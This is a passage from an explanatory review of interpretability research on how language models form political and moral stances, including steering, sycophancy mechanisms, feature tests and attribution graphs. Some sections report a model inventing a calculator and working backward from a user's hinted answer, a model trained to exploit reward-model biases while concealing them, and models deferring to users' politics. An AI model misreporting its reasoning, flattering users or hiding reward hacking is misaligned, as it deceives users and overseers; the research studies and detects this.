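The closest example to the abortion question comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, who steered the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. To find a direction for a concept, they collect labelled prompts (64 can be enough) and train a predictor at every layer to tell from the activations whether the concept is present. They then take the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive and add it at every layer and token:

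new activation = old activation + ε · concept direction

where ε is a strength that they choose for each concept.

One prompt was the statement "Abortion should be accessible to all who need it." The unmodified model described this as a complex and highly debated issue and began to list arguments. With the "Democrat" directions added, it put abortion under a heading about fundamental human rights and listed the benefits of access. In another prompt, the user said the right to life matters more than the right to choose and asked for the model's view. The unmodified model answered that both sides had valid arguments. With the "Republican" directions added, it answered that the right to life should take precedence.

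Both interventions steered the model in the direction the user already leaned, as did those in the paper's examples on guns and immigration. The directions may therefore have worked partly by removing the model's reluctance to agree with the user. Adding the "Republican" directions to the first prompt would have been a better test. Each political case is also a single example, and the paper doesn't report how often the method works or compare the directions with a random one. The evidence is better for other concepts. For example, to test steering from Python to JavaScript, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the translations and compared five ways of finding the direction.

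A "Democrat" direction also combines many issues. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits left and right into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. It uses about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements, which GPT-4o wrote based on news headlines, to find directions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Abortion falls under the civil dimension, together with guns, free speech, voting and civil rights, and the left-hand end is labelled "liberty". That label fits abortion better than guns, because American conservatives are usually the ones who appeal to liberty on guns.

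Separating the economic and civil dimensions also matters inside the model. In Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8, but −0.17 by layer 28. Pushing the model towards the economic left in an early layer could therefore also push it a good deal towards civil authority.

Simple classifiers could read a statement's leaning from the activations with an average accuracy of 92 to 96 percent, depending on the model. Steering was less straightforward. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about raising taxes on the rich and pushed the activations in layers 15 to 25 towards the political right. The model's leading candidate for the next word became "negative", but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, as in "This is a subjective question". In Llama3-8B, a push against the leaning of the input strengthened the word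 "neutral". If late layers tend to turn such a push into a hedge, it should be easier to steer a model towards the user's view than away from it. That possibility is another reason to be careful with the abortion examples.

The answer also depends on the strength of the push. On a question about inherited wealth, a right-leaning push of 1.5 made Mistral-7B defend inheritance while still mentioning concerns. At 2.5, the answer still leaned right, but its sentences were less coherent.

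### Neurons that move several topics at once

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset, can spread a stance from one topic to others. A model trained on right-leaning answers about race may also move to the right on the economy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the model and scored every neuron:

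score = √( average over tokens of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)² )

The researchers kept roughly the top 5 percent of neurons for each topic. They called the neurons that qualified on all six topics "general political neurons", and the others they kept were specific to certain topics. The general neurons made up about 4.35 percent of the model's neurons, or about 20,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. The six topics included gender and sexuality but not abortion.

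The researchers then ran the right-leaning copy, recorded the activations of these neurons, and inserted them into the original model while it wrote its answers. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the right on every topic. Inserting the activations of neurons for one topic clearly moved the answers on that topic and had little effect on the rest.

In a second experiment, they froze the general neurons during right-leaning training. The following scores for Llama-3.1-8B measure how far the stance on the other topics shifted, with −1 for a left-leaning answer and 1 for a right-leaning one:

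| Training topic | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6 percent for this model. That figure seems to be the average drop in the score, 0.21 points. Relative to ordinary training, the spread fell by about a third. Freezing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters.

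It does matter for how training moves a stance, but that is a different question from how the original model arrived at its own. The researchers selected these neurons because training had changed them most, so we would expect them to carry much of what training added. The measurements also couldn't register a hedged answer, because the prompt asked for an answer that subtly conveyed a political leaning and GPT-4o-mini had to classify every answer as left or right.

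### Moral judgments

Some of the moral studies have better controls. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) started from a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Arguments about abortion plausibly draw on several of these, particularly care and sanctity. They used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and subtracted the average activation for a contrast group from the average for that foundation. One contrast group consisted of breaches of social convention, which helps separate a moral concern from the general idea of rule-breaking.

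They steered 14 models along these directions and gave them a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed almost linearly with the strength of the push. The effects were fairly small. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42 rating points for a push as large as the activation. The models kept their general abilities up to pushes of about 20 percent of that size, which would move this model's rating by about 0.28 points. The slope for the base version was only 0.41, so later training made Llama easier to steer. It did the same for Mistral but made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

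Yu and colleagues also steered four models using the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each direction. Steering with these features worked better than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. The effects extended to a question about political ideology, where answers were more conservative when loyalty, authority and sanctity were raised, consistent with studies of people.

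A direction can reliably affect a model's answers while being only a rough guide to what a text is about. On Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content, these directions in the base models separated posts about a moral foundation from the social-norm baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even at the best layer.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, studied direct verdicts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They built 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they computed the difference in activation at the last token, rescaled it, and added it in ten MLP layers. They then measured the gap in logits between words like "acceptable" and words like "wrong".

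A shift counted as a success if it went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078, a threshold that only 5 percent of shifts on neutral prompts (about the weather, for instance) had passed. At the best strength (1.2), 57 pairs succeeded, or 20.1 percent, compared with 3.5 percent at a strength of 1.0. This is a modest result, because a shift of 0.078 changes the odds between two words by only about 8 percent. Liga and Yu also set the threshold using strengths of up to 1.0. Neutral prompts might have shifted more at 1.2, in which case the threshold would have been higher and fewer pairs would have passed.

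In their most striking result, nudging the five late-layer neurons with the largest contrast "flipped" all 284 pairs, and reversing the nudge reversed the flip. But they had first tested each neuron and set its sign so that it pushed in the intended direction, and the threshold for a flip was only half as high here. A pair could count as flipped without any change in which word the model preferred. They did not test random directions, which would show how much of this effect any nudge can produce, and left that to future work.

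### Circuits for "us" and "them"

Language models tend to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) traced this bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The study used 660 prompts about 165 identities, including political ones, and measured the probability of positive words minus that of negative words among the likely next tokens.

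The nodes of their circuits are attention heads and whole MLP layers, which are much coarser than features. They scored each connection by estimating how much the bias would change if the signal along it came from a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder such as "abc" replaced the identity. To test the scores, they replaced the signals along the top 1 percent of connections and compared the effect with that of an equal number of random connections:

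| Model | Fall in bias, top connections | Fall in bias, random connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top connections matter two to four times as much as random ones, but they don't form a complete circuit. When Prama and colleagues kept only the 30 highest-scoring connections, the measure differed from its full-model value by 61 to 86 percent. They describe this as recovering a substantial part of the signal, which seems overstated.

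Further training also changed the circuits, much more in some models than in others. After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to group bias, GPT-2 Small kept 92 percent of its 300 most important connections for positivity about "us", while Llama-2 kept 2 percent. Training meant to reduce the bias left 98 percent of these connections in place in GPT-2 Small and none in Llama-3, although Llama-3 kept 84 percent of the connections for both kinds of bias combined. A circuit for a stance on abortion might change just as much, in which case researchers would have to trace it again in each version of a model.

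Replacing the connections also made the models worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting ordinary text. Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. This makes the fall in bias harder to interpret, since a model may favour "us" less only because it has become worse at predicting any word.

### Why a successful push may not explain the answer

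Researchers may be able to change a model's answer by pushing along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. A strong push can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, and later layers may respond in ways that play no part in ordinary answers. The inventors of a method sometimes present this as an advantage. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a co-author of the study by Beaglehole and colleagues (*Science*, February 2026), told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. If so, some of what it activates may never be active when a person asks about abortion. The same objection applies to the test of the Texas step, in which Hanna and colleagues multiplied the California features by ten.

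A hospital's power supply illustrates what a push can and can't establish. It normally runs on mains electricity, and a backup generator starts if the mains fail. Both supply the wards through the same wiring.

| Part | Can it light the wards when switched on? | Do the lights go out without it? | Is it in use on an ordinary day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains supply | yes | no, the generator starts | yes |
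| Generator | yes | no, the mains are on | no |
| Wiring | no, it needs a source of power | yes | yes |

The columns correspond to sufficiency, necessity and natural use, and no two parts have the same pattern of answers. Starting the generator during a power cut and seeing the lights come on shows that it can light the wards, but not that it lit them yesterday. Disconnecting the mains wouldn't show what lit them yesterday either, because the generator would keep the lights on.

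When steering with the "Republican" directions makes Llama argue for the right to life, those directions are enough to produce that answer at that steering strength. The model's usual answer may depend on something else entirely.

### Testing features at their natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a way to find out. They distinguish four claims about a feature: that it tracks a concept, that changing it can control a behaviour, that its natural values are sufficient for the behaviour, and that the model uses it. For the last two, they set the feature only to values that it takes on real prompts. They need matched pairs of prompts, one that produces the behaviour (the target) and one that produces less of it (the comparison), and they run three tests:

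- Installation copies the feature's value from the target into the comparison and measures how much of the behaviour appears.
- Removal copies the value the other way and measures how much of the behaviour disappears.
- Rescue disturbs an earlier part of the model on the target prompt, so that both the feature and the behaviour change. It then restores only the feature and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

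The first two scores are fractions of the natural difference between the prompts:

installation = (comparison with installed value − comparison) / (target − comparison)

removal = (target − target with removed value) / (target − comparison)

The rescue score is the fraction of the disturbance that restoring the feature undoes. The installation score measures sufficiency, and the larger of the other two scores measures how much the model uses the feature.

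Che and Li's main case is a published feature in Gemma 2 2B-IT that is active on names the model doesn't know. Steering it strongly on 400 questions about unfamiliar people, films, places and songs raised the share of replies without an answer from 33 to 79 percent. When they set the feature to a high but natural value at the name only, the share rose by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. When they set it far above its natural range at the same token, the share rose by 12 points.

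They applied the tests to this feature, to its counterpart for known names, and to three other representations:

| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "unknown name" direction | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| "unknown name" direction | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
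| "unknown name" feature | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "known name" feature | Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The grammar features score highly on every test, so the tests can detect a set of features that accounts for a behaviour. The Llama direction almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. Removing the Gemma direction has a larger effect. The single features had strong effects when steered, but they account for little of the behaviour.

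A separate experiment by Che and Li rules out the possibility that such low scores came from editing the wrong place. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points when questions used a subject's common name instead of a rare one, such as an abbreviation for a video game. Copying the whole residual vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of these points, but copying only the "known name" feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The useful information was therefore at that location, but not in this feature.

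The scores also depend on the method used to set feature values. For the grammar features, a second method came closer to the requested values, but the installation score fell to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input rather than the feature values, and the two methods change the stream differently.

### What the political and moral studies establish

By Che and Li's standard, most of the stance studies are about control. They differ in where the new values come from:

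| Study | Source of the new values | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | a learned direction at a chosen strength | steering |
| Yu and colleagues | a learned direction, scaled to the size of the activation | steering |
| Liga and Yu | the difference between two real prompts, rescaled | between steering and installation |
| Zhang and colleagues | a fine-tuned copy of the model | installation, but from another model |
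| Prama and colleagues | a matched prompt in the same model | removal |

Yu and colleagues come closer to natural conditions than the other steering studies because they checked that modest pushes left general ability intact. But a modest push can still be unnatural. In an invented example, an activation has a length of 100, and its component along the "sanctity" direction varies by 5 between ordinary prompts. A push of 20 percent of the activation's length adds 20, four times the natural variation. Of the studies in the table, Prama and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence that a model uses its internal features, but it concerns the tone of sentences about groups, not a position on an issue.

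A test of natural use on abortion would need two matched prompts on which the same model takes different positions. The prompts could differ in the user's stated identity, which changed some assistants' answers in Timoneda's audit. GPT-5.5's answers to strongly liberal users were well in favour of legal abortion, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle. The experiment would need an open model whose answers shift similarly.

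Suppose that in such a model, the gap between the logits of "Legal" and "Illegal" is 4 for a liberal user and 1 for a conservative one, a difference of 3 between users. Copying the value of a "partisan" direction from the liberal prompt into the conservative one raises the gap from 1 to 1.6, so the installation score is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Copying the conservative prompt's value into the liberal one lowers the gap from 4 to 1.9, so the removal score is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. The model would then be using the direction to adapt to the user, although the direction can't produce the adaptation by itself. A strong push along the direction might raise the gap to 9, but the researcher couldn't infer either of these facts from that result.

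### The best reply, and what ablation adds

The best reply to the objection is that these tests can miss features the model uses. Several parts of a model often carry the same information, and later layers can compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. Che and Li accept this and say that such self-repair could explain the low removal score in Llama. An edit at one token can also miss a computation spread over many. When Che and Li set a direction for refusing instructions to zero at one layer and token, the refusal rate fell by 5 points, but removing it at every layer and position lowered the rate by 45 points.

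Yu and colleagues found a linear relationship between steering strength and effect, which makes it unlikely that the effect is entirely an artefact. If the effect is proportional to the strength, weak steering within the natural range should have a small effect of the same kind, so strong steering doesn't seem to trigger something new. The slope alone doesn't determine how much of the difference between two ordinary answers comes from that direction, because this also depends on how much activation along the direction varies between the prompts. With the slope of 1.42 and the hypothetical variation of 5 percent, the contribution would be about 0.07 rating points.

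Ablation under normal conditions tests more directly whether a feature contributes to an answer. The researcher asks an ordinary question and removes one feature that is already active. If the answer changes, the feature was contributing to it. In the experiment on harmful context in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the "refuse and redirect" feature was already active, and suppressing it restored the correct answers. Zero is a common natural value for a sparse feature, but it may be unusual for a neuron or a dense direction, where substituting a value from a matched prompt is safer.

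A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the feature or other features may do the same job when it is removed. The researcher can then ablate the feature at all positions, or together with features that seem to play the same role, though Prama and colleagues' results suggest that broad ablations soon damage the model in general. Comparing the effect with that of ablating random features, and with the effect on an unrelated question, as in the abortion protocol above, is therefore most important when the ablation is large.

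An attribution graph helps in choosing what to ablate because its edges already reflect each feature's natural value on the prompt. Suppose a model normally hedges on abortion but argues for a ban when pushed along a "Republican" direction. If ablating that direction leaves the hedge unchanged, while ablating the "contested topic" features makes the model take a side, those features explain the hedge better than the direction does, even if pushing along the direction produced more dramatic text.

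## Can a graph show that the model's stated reasons are not the real ones?

Suppose a model writes three sentences about bodily autonomy and then concludes that abortion should be legal. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. The three sentences may well have led to the conclusion. But "legal" may have been the likely answer from the start, or the user may have hinted at an answer and the model written an argument to fit it. The reply could look the same in each case.

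A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't match the computation that led to the answer. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so an unfaithful chain of thought can still contain sound arguments.

### Three arithmetic problems

The clearest cases come from arithmetic, where it's easier to say what a real calculation would look like. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three problems and traced how it produced a number in its written working for each one.

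One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku found it by computing the square root of 64, so its written working matched its computation.

Another prompt required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and Haiku seems to have guessed. This conclusion is weaker than the previous one because the graph is incomplete and may have left out part of how Haiku reached its answer. For example, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

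The last problem asked Haiku to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which it had reached by working backward from the user's answer. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5, which promoted the 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in Haiku by suppressing its features for "4", "5" or division by 5, which moved the answer away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. Haiku's working on the cosine problem consistently arrived at whatever number the user had given, while its working on the square root problem always arrived at 8 as the root of 64, despite some second-guessing. This second test is especially convincing because it needs no features or transcoders, and the difference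 matched the prediction from the graphs.

Haiku misreported how it got 0.8 for the cosine, but the 0.8 probably did help produce the final answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. A researcher who traced only the final answer might have found a path from the 0.8 and concluded that the written working was faithful. To see the problem, the researcher would also have to trace how Haiku produced the 0.8. Similarly, for a reply about abortion, researchers would need to trace the words of the argument as well as the verdict.

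A graph can also reveal an influence that the text never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The training also penalised any mention of these biases. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The graph for such a verse contained features related to the biases, and suppressing them reduced the verse's probability from about 48 to 12 percent.

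In both studies, the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The graph of the cosine problem also did not show why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because the method freezes attention.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

Inspecting graphs by hand is too slow for long replies. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, from May 2026, proposes an automatic detector called CIE-Scorer. It runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Dasdan and colleagues asked about abortion, and works as follows:

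1. In each sentence, it discards the tokens the model was most certain about. It replaces each remaining token in turn, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. It keeps a few tokens with large effects.
2. It builds a small attribution graph for the sentence, starting from the last of these tokens and using only features at the selected positions.
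3. A neural network compresses the graph into a list of numbers, the "internal" version of the sentence. The "external" version is the average of the model's activations at layer 15 over the whole sentence, converted to the same format.
4. It links the sentences into two larger graphs, one internal and one external. Each sentence connects to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.
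5. It matches the two graphs as closely as possible and measures what still differs:

distance = α · (difference in links) + (1 − α) · (difference in sentence vectors)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the reasoning unfaithful.

The study compared CIE-Scorer with 11 other methods on four datasets. Some of the others edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and one uses another language model to judge the text. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged replies that were unfaithful and the share of unfaithful replies that the method flagged.

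| Dataset | Accuracy, CIE-Scorer | Accuracy, best other method | F1, CIE-Scorer | F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

The circuits seem to contribute to CIE-Scorer's accuracy, which fell by 10 points on average without the network that encodes them. An earlier circuit-based method ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, but CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69 percent fewer tokens and could handle them all.

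However, the labels treated as correct came from people who looked for observable signs of unfaithfulness, such as an argument that seems to rationalise a predetermined answer. Nobody had independently established what the model computed. Training also pushed the two graphs together for replies labelled faithful and apart for the others. A large distance therefore means a reply resembles those that people considered unfaithful. This is useful, but it doesn't directly measure a mismatch between the model's stated reasons and its computation.

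The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and most other subjects, so we can't assume it would work on moral arguments, which the study didn't include. Even if it did work on them, a high score for a reply about abortion wouldn't identify what led the model to its answer.

### When the user reveals a political side

The user's politics are an obvious candidate for an unstated reason behind a model's answer. Timoneda's audit found that some assistants changed their answers on abortion when users revealed their views, and later studies found similar shifts across many topics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) placed short user biographies before survey questions on ten issues, including abortion in the United States and Australia. On a five-point scale, the average gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 for Claude Haiku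 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect.

Real users rarely reveal only a label. They also give arguments and use loaded words, which can change an answer by themselves. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the terminology, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", answers switched sides in 16.9 percent of the paired questions for open models and 4.2 percent for closed models.

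Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's stated opinion. They tested 13 models on 450 policy questions, none about abortion. The models received a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from the user, both, or neither. Other models scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

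The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. For Kimi K2.5, the gap between replies to right- and left-leaning identities was 15.8 points. For stated opinions the gap was −5.2, so its replies moved away from the user's view. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gaps were 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, though the scoring models agreed less about replies to such mixed messages.

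Shifts caused by identity were also harder to notice. The share of replies that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 percent with no signal of the user's identity or opinion to 20 percent with an identity and 28 percent with an opinion. These results do not show that the models concealed their reasons, because the instructions told them not to mention the user's social category.

### Where a user's opinion enters the computation

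Researchers call a model's deference to the user sycophancy. They have traced it inside models mostly with factual questions, where they can tell when a model abandons a correct answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with the opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the preference for the user's answer became dominant around layer 19 of 32.

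Wang and colleagues then copied activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, which reduced agreement in Llama by 36 percent. But they did this in the last layer, where the activations almost determine the output, so the result shows that the runs differ there without showing how the opinion caused the difference.

Looking for attention heads that predict a sycophantic answer has a similar weakness. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to find such heads, then steered the model along the resulting directions. A head could predict a sycophantic answer because it carries the user's opinion or merely because it carries the answer the model is about to give.

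Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a way to separate the effect of a user's opinion from that of a change in answer letter. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly alone but wrongly after the user stated a wrong opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without adding any opinion. The model's answer changes from D to B in both cases, but the user's opinion causes only the first change.

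They copied activations at the last token from the original run into each of the others, one layer at a time, and computed

recovery = (gap after copying − gap before copying) / (gap in the original run − gap before copying)

where the gap is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. With swapped letters, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve an answer. With the user's opinion, it began to rise around layer 12. So the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

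A few early attention heads carried most of this information. Replacing the outputs of the four most important ones with those from the original run cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the user described an answer without naming it, but only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?"

The base model already had most of these heads, but the strongest ones had more than twice as much effect after instruction training. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. In this model, instruction training seems to have strengthened deference that was already there.

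It's unclear whether a political label works through the same heads. When Chen and colleagues moved the heads' outputs to an unrelated question, the outputs did little to promote the user's original answer. The heads apparently pass on a pointer to the option the user prefers, and a later step looks up that option. "I'm a conservative" doesn't point to an option, so the model has to infer one from what conservatives usually think. Fu and colleagues' negative correlation is another reason to suspect a different mechanism.

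Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied a possible part of that mechanism, a direction in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. Tam argues that the model uses this direction to match its replies to a user's inferred politics. But the test prompts were questions and unfinished sentences such as "Medicare for All would", and they contained no information about a user.

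*The Neutral Mask*, a follow-up, reports that five features for partisan policy talk were inactive in the same model on all 84 prompts, including "Abortion access in America should be". Tam suggests that a user's inferred identity could reactivate partisan output. This would be easy to test by adding "I'm a conservative" or "I'm a liberal" to the prompt and checking whether the features become active.

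### What a graph would have to show about abortion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes an argument and then a one-word verdict. For a liberal user, it writes about bodily autonomy, and the logit of "Legal" exceeds that of "Illegal" by 4. For a conservative user, it writes about fetal life, and the gap is 1. Before building any graph, the researcher can exchange the two arguments while leaving the users' introductions in place:

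| User | Argument in the reply | Gap if identity acts directly | Gap if the argument does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| liberal | bodily autonomy | 4 | 4 |
| liberal | fetal life | 4 | 1 |
| conservative | bodily autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| conservative | fetal life | 1 | 1 |

If the gap depends on the user's politics, a graph of the verdict should contain a strong path from the word "liberal", through features for the user's politics, to the gap between the two logits. The path from the sentence about bodily autonomy should be weak. A researcher can check this with the removal test from the previous section. If the researcher sets the features for the user's politics to the values those features have for the conservative user and leaves the argument unchanged, the gap should fall towards 1. A label with no bearing on abortion, such as "I'm a gardener", should have no comparable effect.

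If the gap depends on the argument instead, the user's identity may still have influenced which argument the model used, much as the user's "4" led to the 0.8. To check, the researcher would trace the first word at which the two replies diverge. A path from "liberal" to "autonomy" would mean that the model picked an argument to suit the user and that this argument produced the verdict. The stated reason would be real, but the model might have given someone else a different one.

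Real results would probably be a mixture, and a standard graph could miss part of it because such graphs treat attention as fixed. Attention heads accounted for much of the effect in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the researcher should also test individual heads. The next section covers how closely the graph matches the model.

### Mechanism and justification

One might object that a graph and an argument can't contradict each other, because the graph explains why the model produced the word "legal", while the argument is meant to show that abortion should be legal. If a right to bodily autonomy supports that conclusion, it does so regardless of which features were active. Similarly, how Haiku produced the number 0.8 doesn't affect whether it is a good approximation of the cosine.

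A missing feature doesn't prove much either, because a graph without a "bodily autonomy" feature may still represent that consideration across several features with other labels.

The objection is right about the argument itself, so inspecting a model cannot refute a case for legal abortion. But we can also read "I think abortion should be legal because women have a right to decide" as a claim about what caused the model's answer, and evidence about those causes can count against that claim.

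Evidence about what caused an answer can also weaken its stated justification without refuting it. If a model cites a woman's right to decide about her own body, but its verdict changes with the user's party while everything else stays the same, the cited right can't explain the change, because it applies equally whatever the user's politics. The argument may still be sound, but the model's endorsement is then little evidence that it is. The same problem arose when a user suggested 4 as the answer to the cosine problem. Haiku's working looked like an independent check, but Haiku would have confirmed other numbers too.

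How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. If the user's identity lowers the gap only from 4 to 3.5, the model still favours "Legal" for both users, so the effect gives little reason to distrust the verdict.

It also depends on whether the cue is irrelevant, which a graph can't show. A user's religion is relevant if they ask what their faith teaches about abortion, and a good argument from the user should be able to change the answer. One could even defend deferring to a bare opinion on the grounds that other people's opinions are evidence. But then an expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percent.

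Comparing the answers given to different users is enough to show that a verdict depends on their politics. The graph helps show whether a label such as "conservative" affected the verdict directly or through the arguments and wording that came with it. This matters because a change of answer is much easier to defend when it is due to a user's good argument rather than the label.

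## How far can an attribution graph be trusted?

An attribution graph can omit part of a model's computation, and it can also show a mechanism the model didn't use. Omissions are easier to detect, because error nodes and completeness scores reveal many of them, whereas a graph that shows a false mechanism may still look complete.

### What the stand-in misses

The stand-in that Ameisen and colleagues tested chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Researchers build graphs from the version with error corrections, so this doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong. But the graphs rely heavily on those corrections, which nobody can interpret.

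On a contested question, the errors could easily be larger than the difference a researcher wants to explain. Suppose the logit of "Legal" exceeds that of "Illegal" by 2.0, with the readable features contributing −0.5 to the gap and the error nodes +2.5. The features alone favour "Illegal", so a diagram of them would explain an answer the model didn't give. The researcher should therefore add up the error nodes' signed contributions to the gap before reading any feature labels.

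Larger dictionaries reduce the error. The share of matching tokens rose with the number of features and was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for per-layer ones. Tracing neurons instead of features avoids error nodes altogether.

### Attention that the graph takes as given

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they miss any influence a word has by changing what the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues saw a likely example when their model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but showed very little influence from "National". They suspect the word mainly affects attention.

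In the same way, the word "conservative" in a question about abortion might make the model attend more to a phrase about fetal life and less to one about bodily autonomy. The graph would show a strong path from "fetal life" to the answer and almost nothing from "conservative". A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the user's politics did not affect the answer.

The usual test would not catch this mistake. In their interventions, Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns at their original values. If a researcher suppresses the features for the user's politics, the verdict may stay the same because attention is fixed, which is also why the graph showed no path. It's safer to run the intervention again with attention free to change. A large difference between the two results means attention is an important part of the explanation.

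A more complete repair is to trace the attention patterns themselves, as Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) does. Leaving out some scaling, an attention head compares the vector at the current position, x, with the vector at an earlier one, z, as follows:

score = xᵀ W z

where W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If x is approximately a sum of features with activations fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and z a sum with activations gⱼ and directions dⱼ, the score splits into pairs:

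score ≈ sum over all i and j of fᵢ · gⱼ · (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

Each term measures how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raise or lower the score. Suppose a "conservative user" feature has an activation of 2, and features for fetal life and bodily autonomy, at two different earlier positions, each have an activation of 3. If the interactions are 0.2 and −0.1, the pairs contribute 1.2 and −0.6 to their scores. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the difference of 1.8 makes the head attend about six times as strongly to the phrase about fetal life as to the one about bodily autonomy, other things being equal. Anthropic's study of harmful context in multiple-choice questions, described earlier, relied on interactions of this kind.

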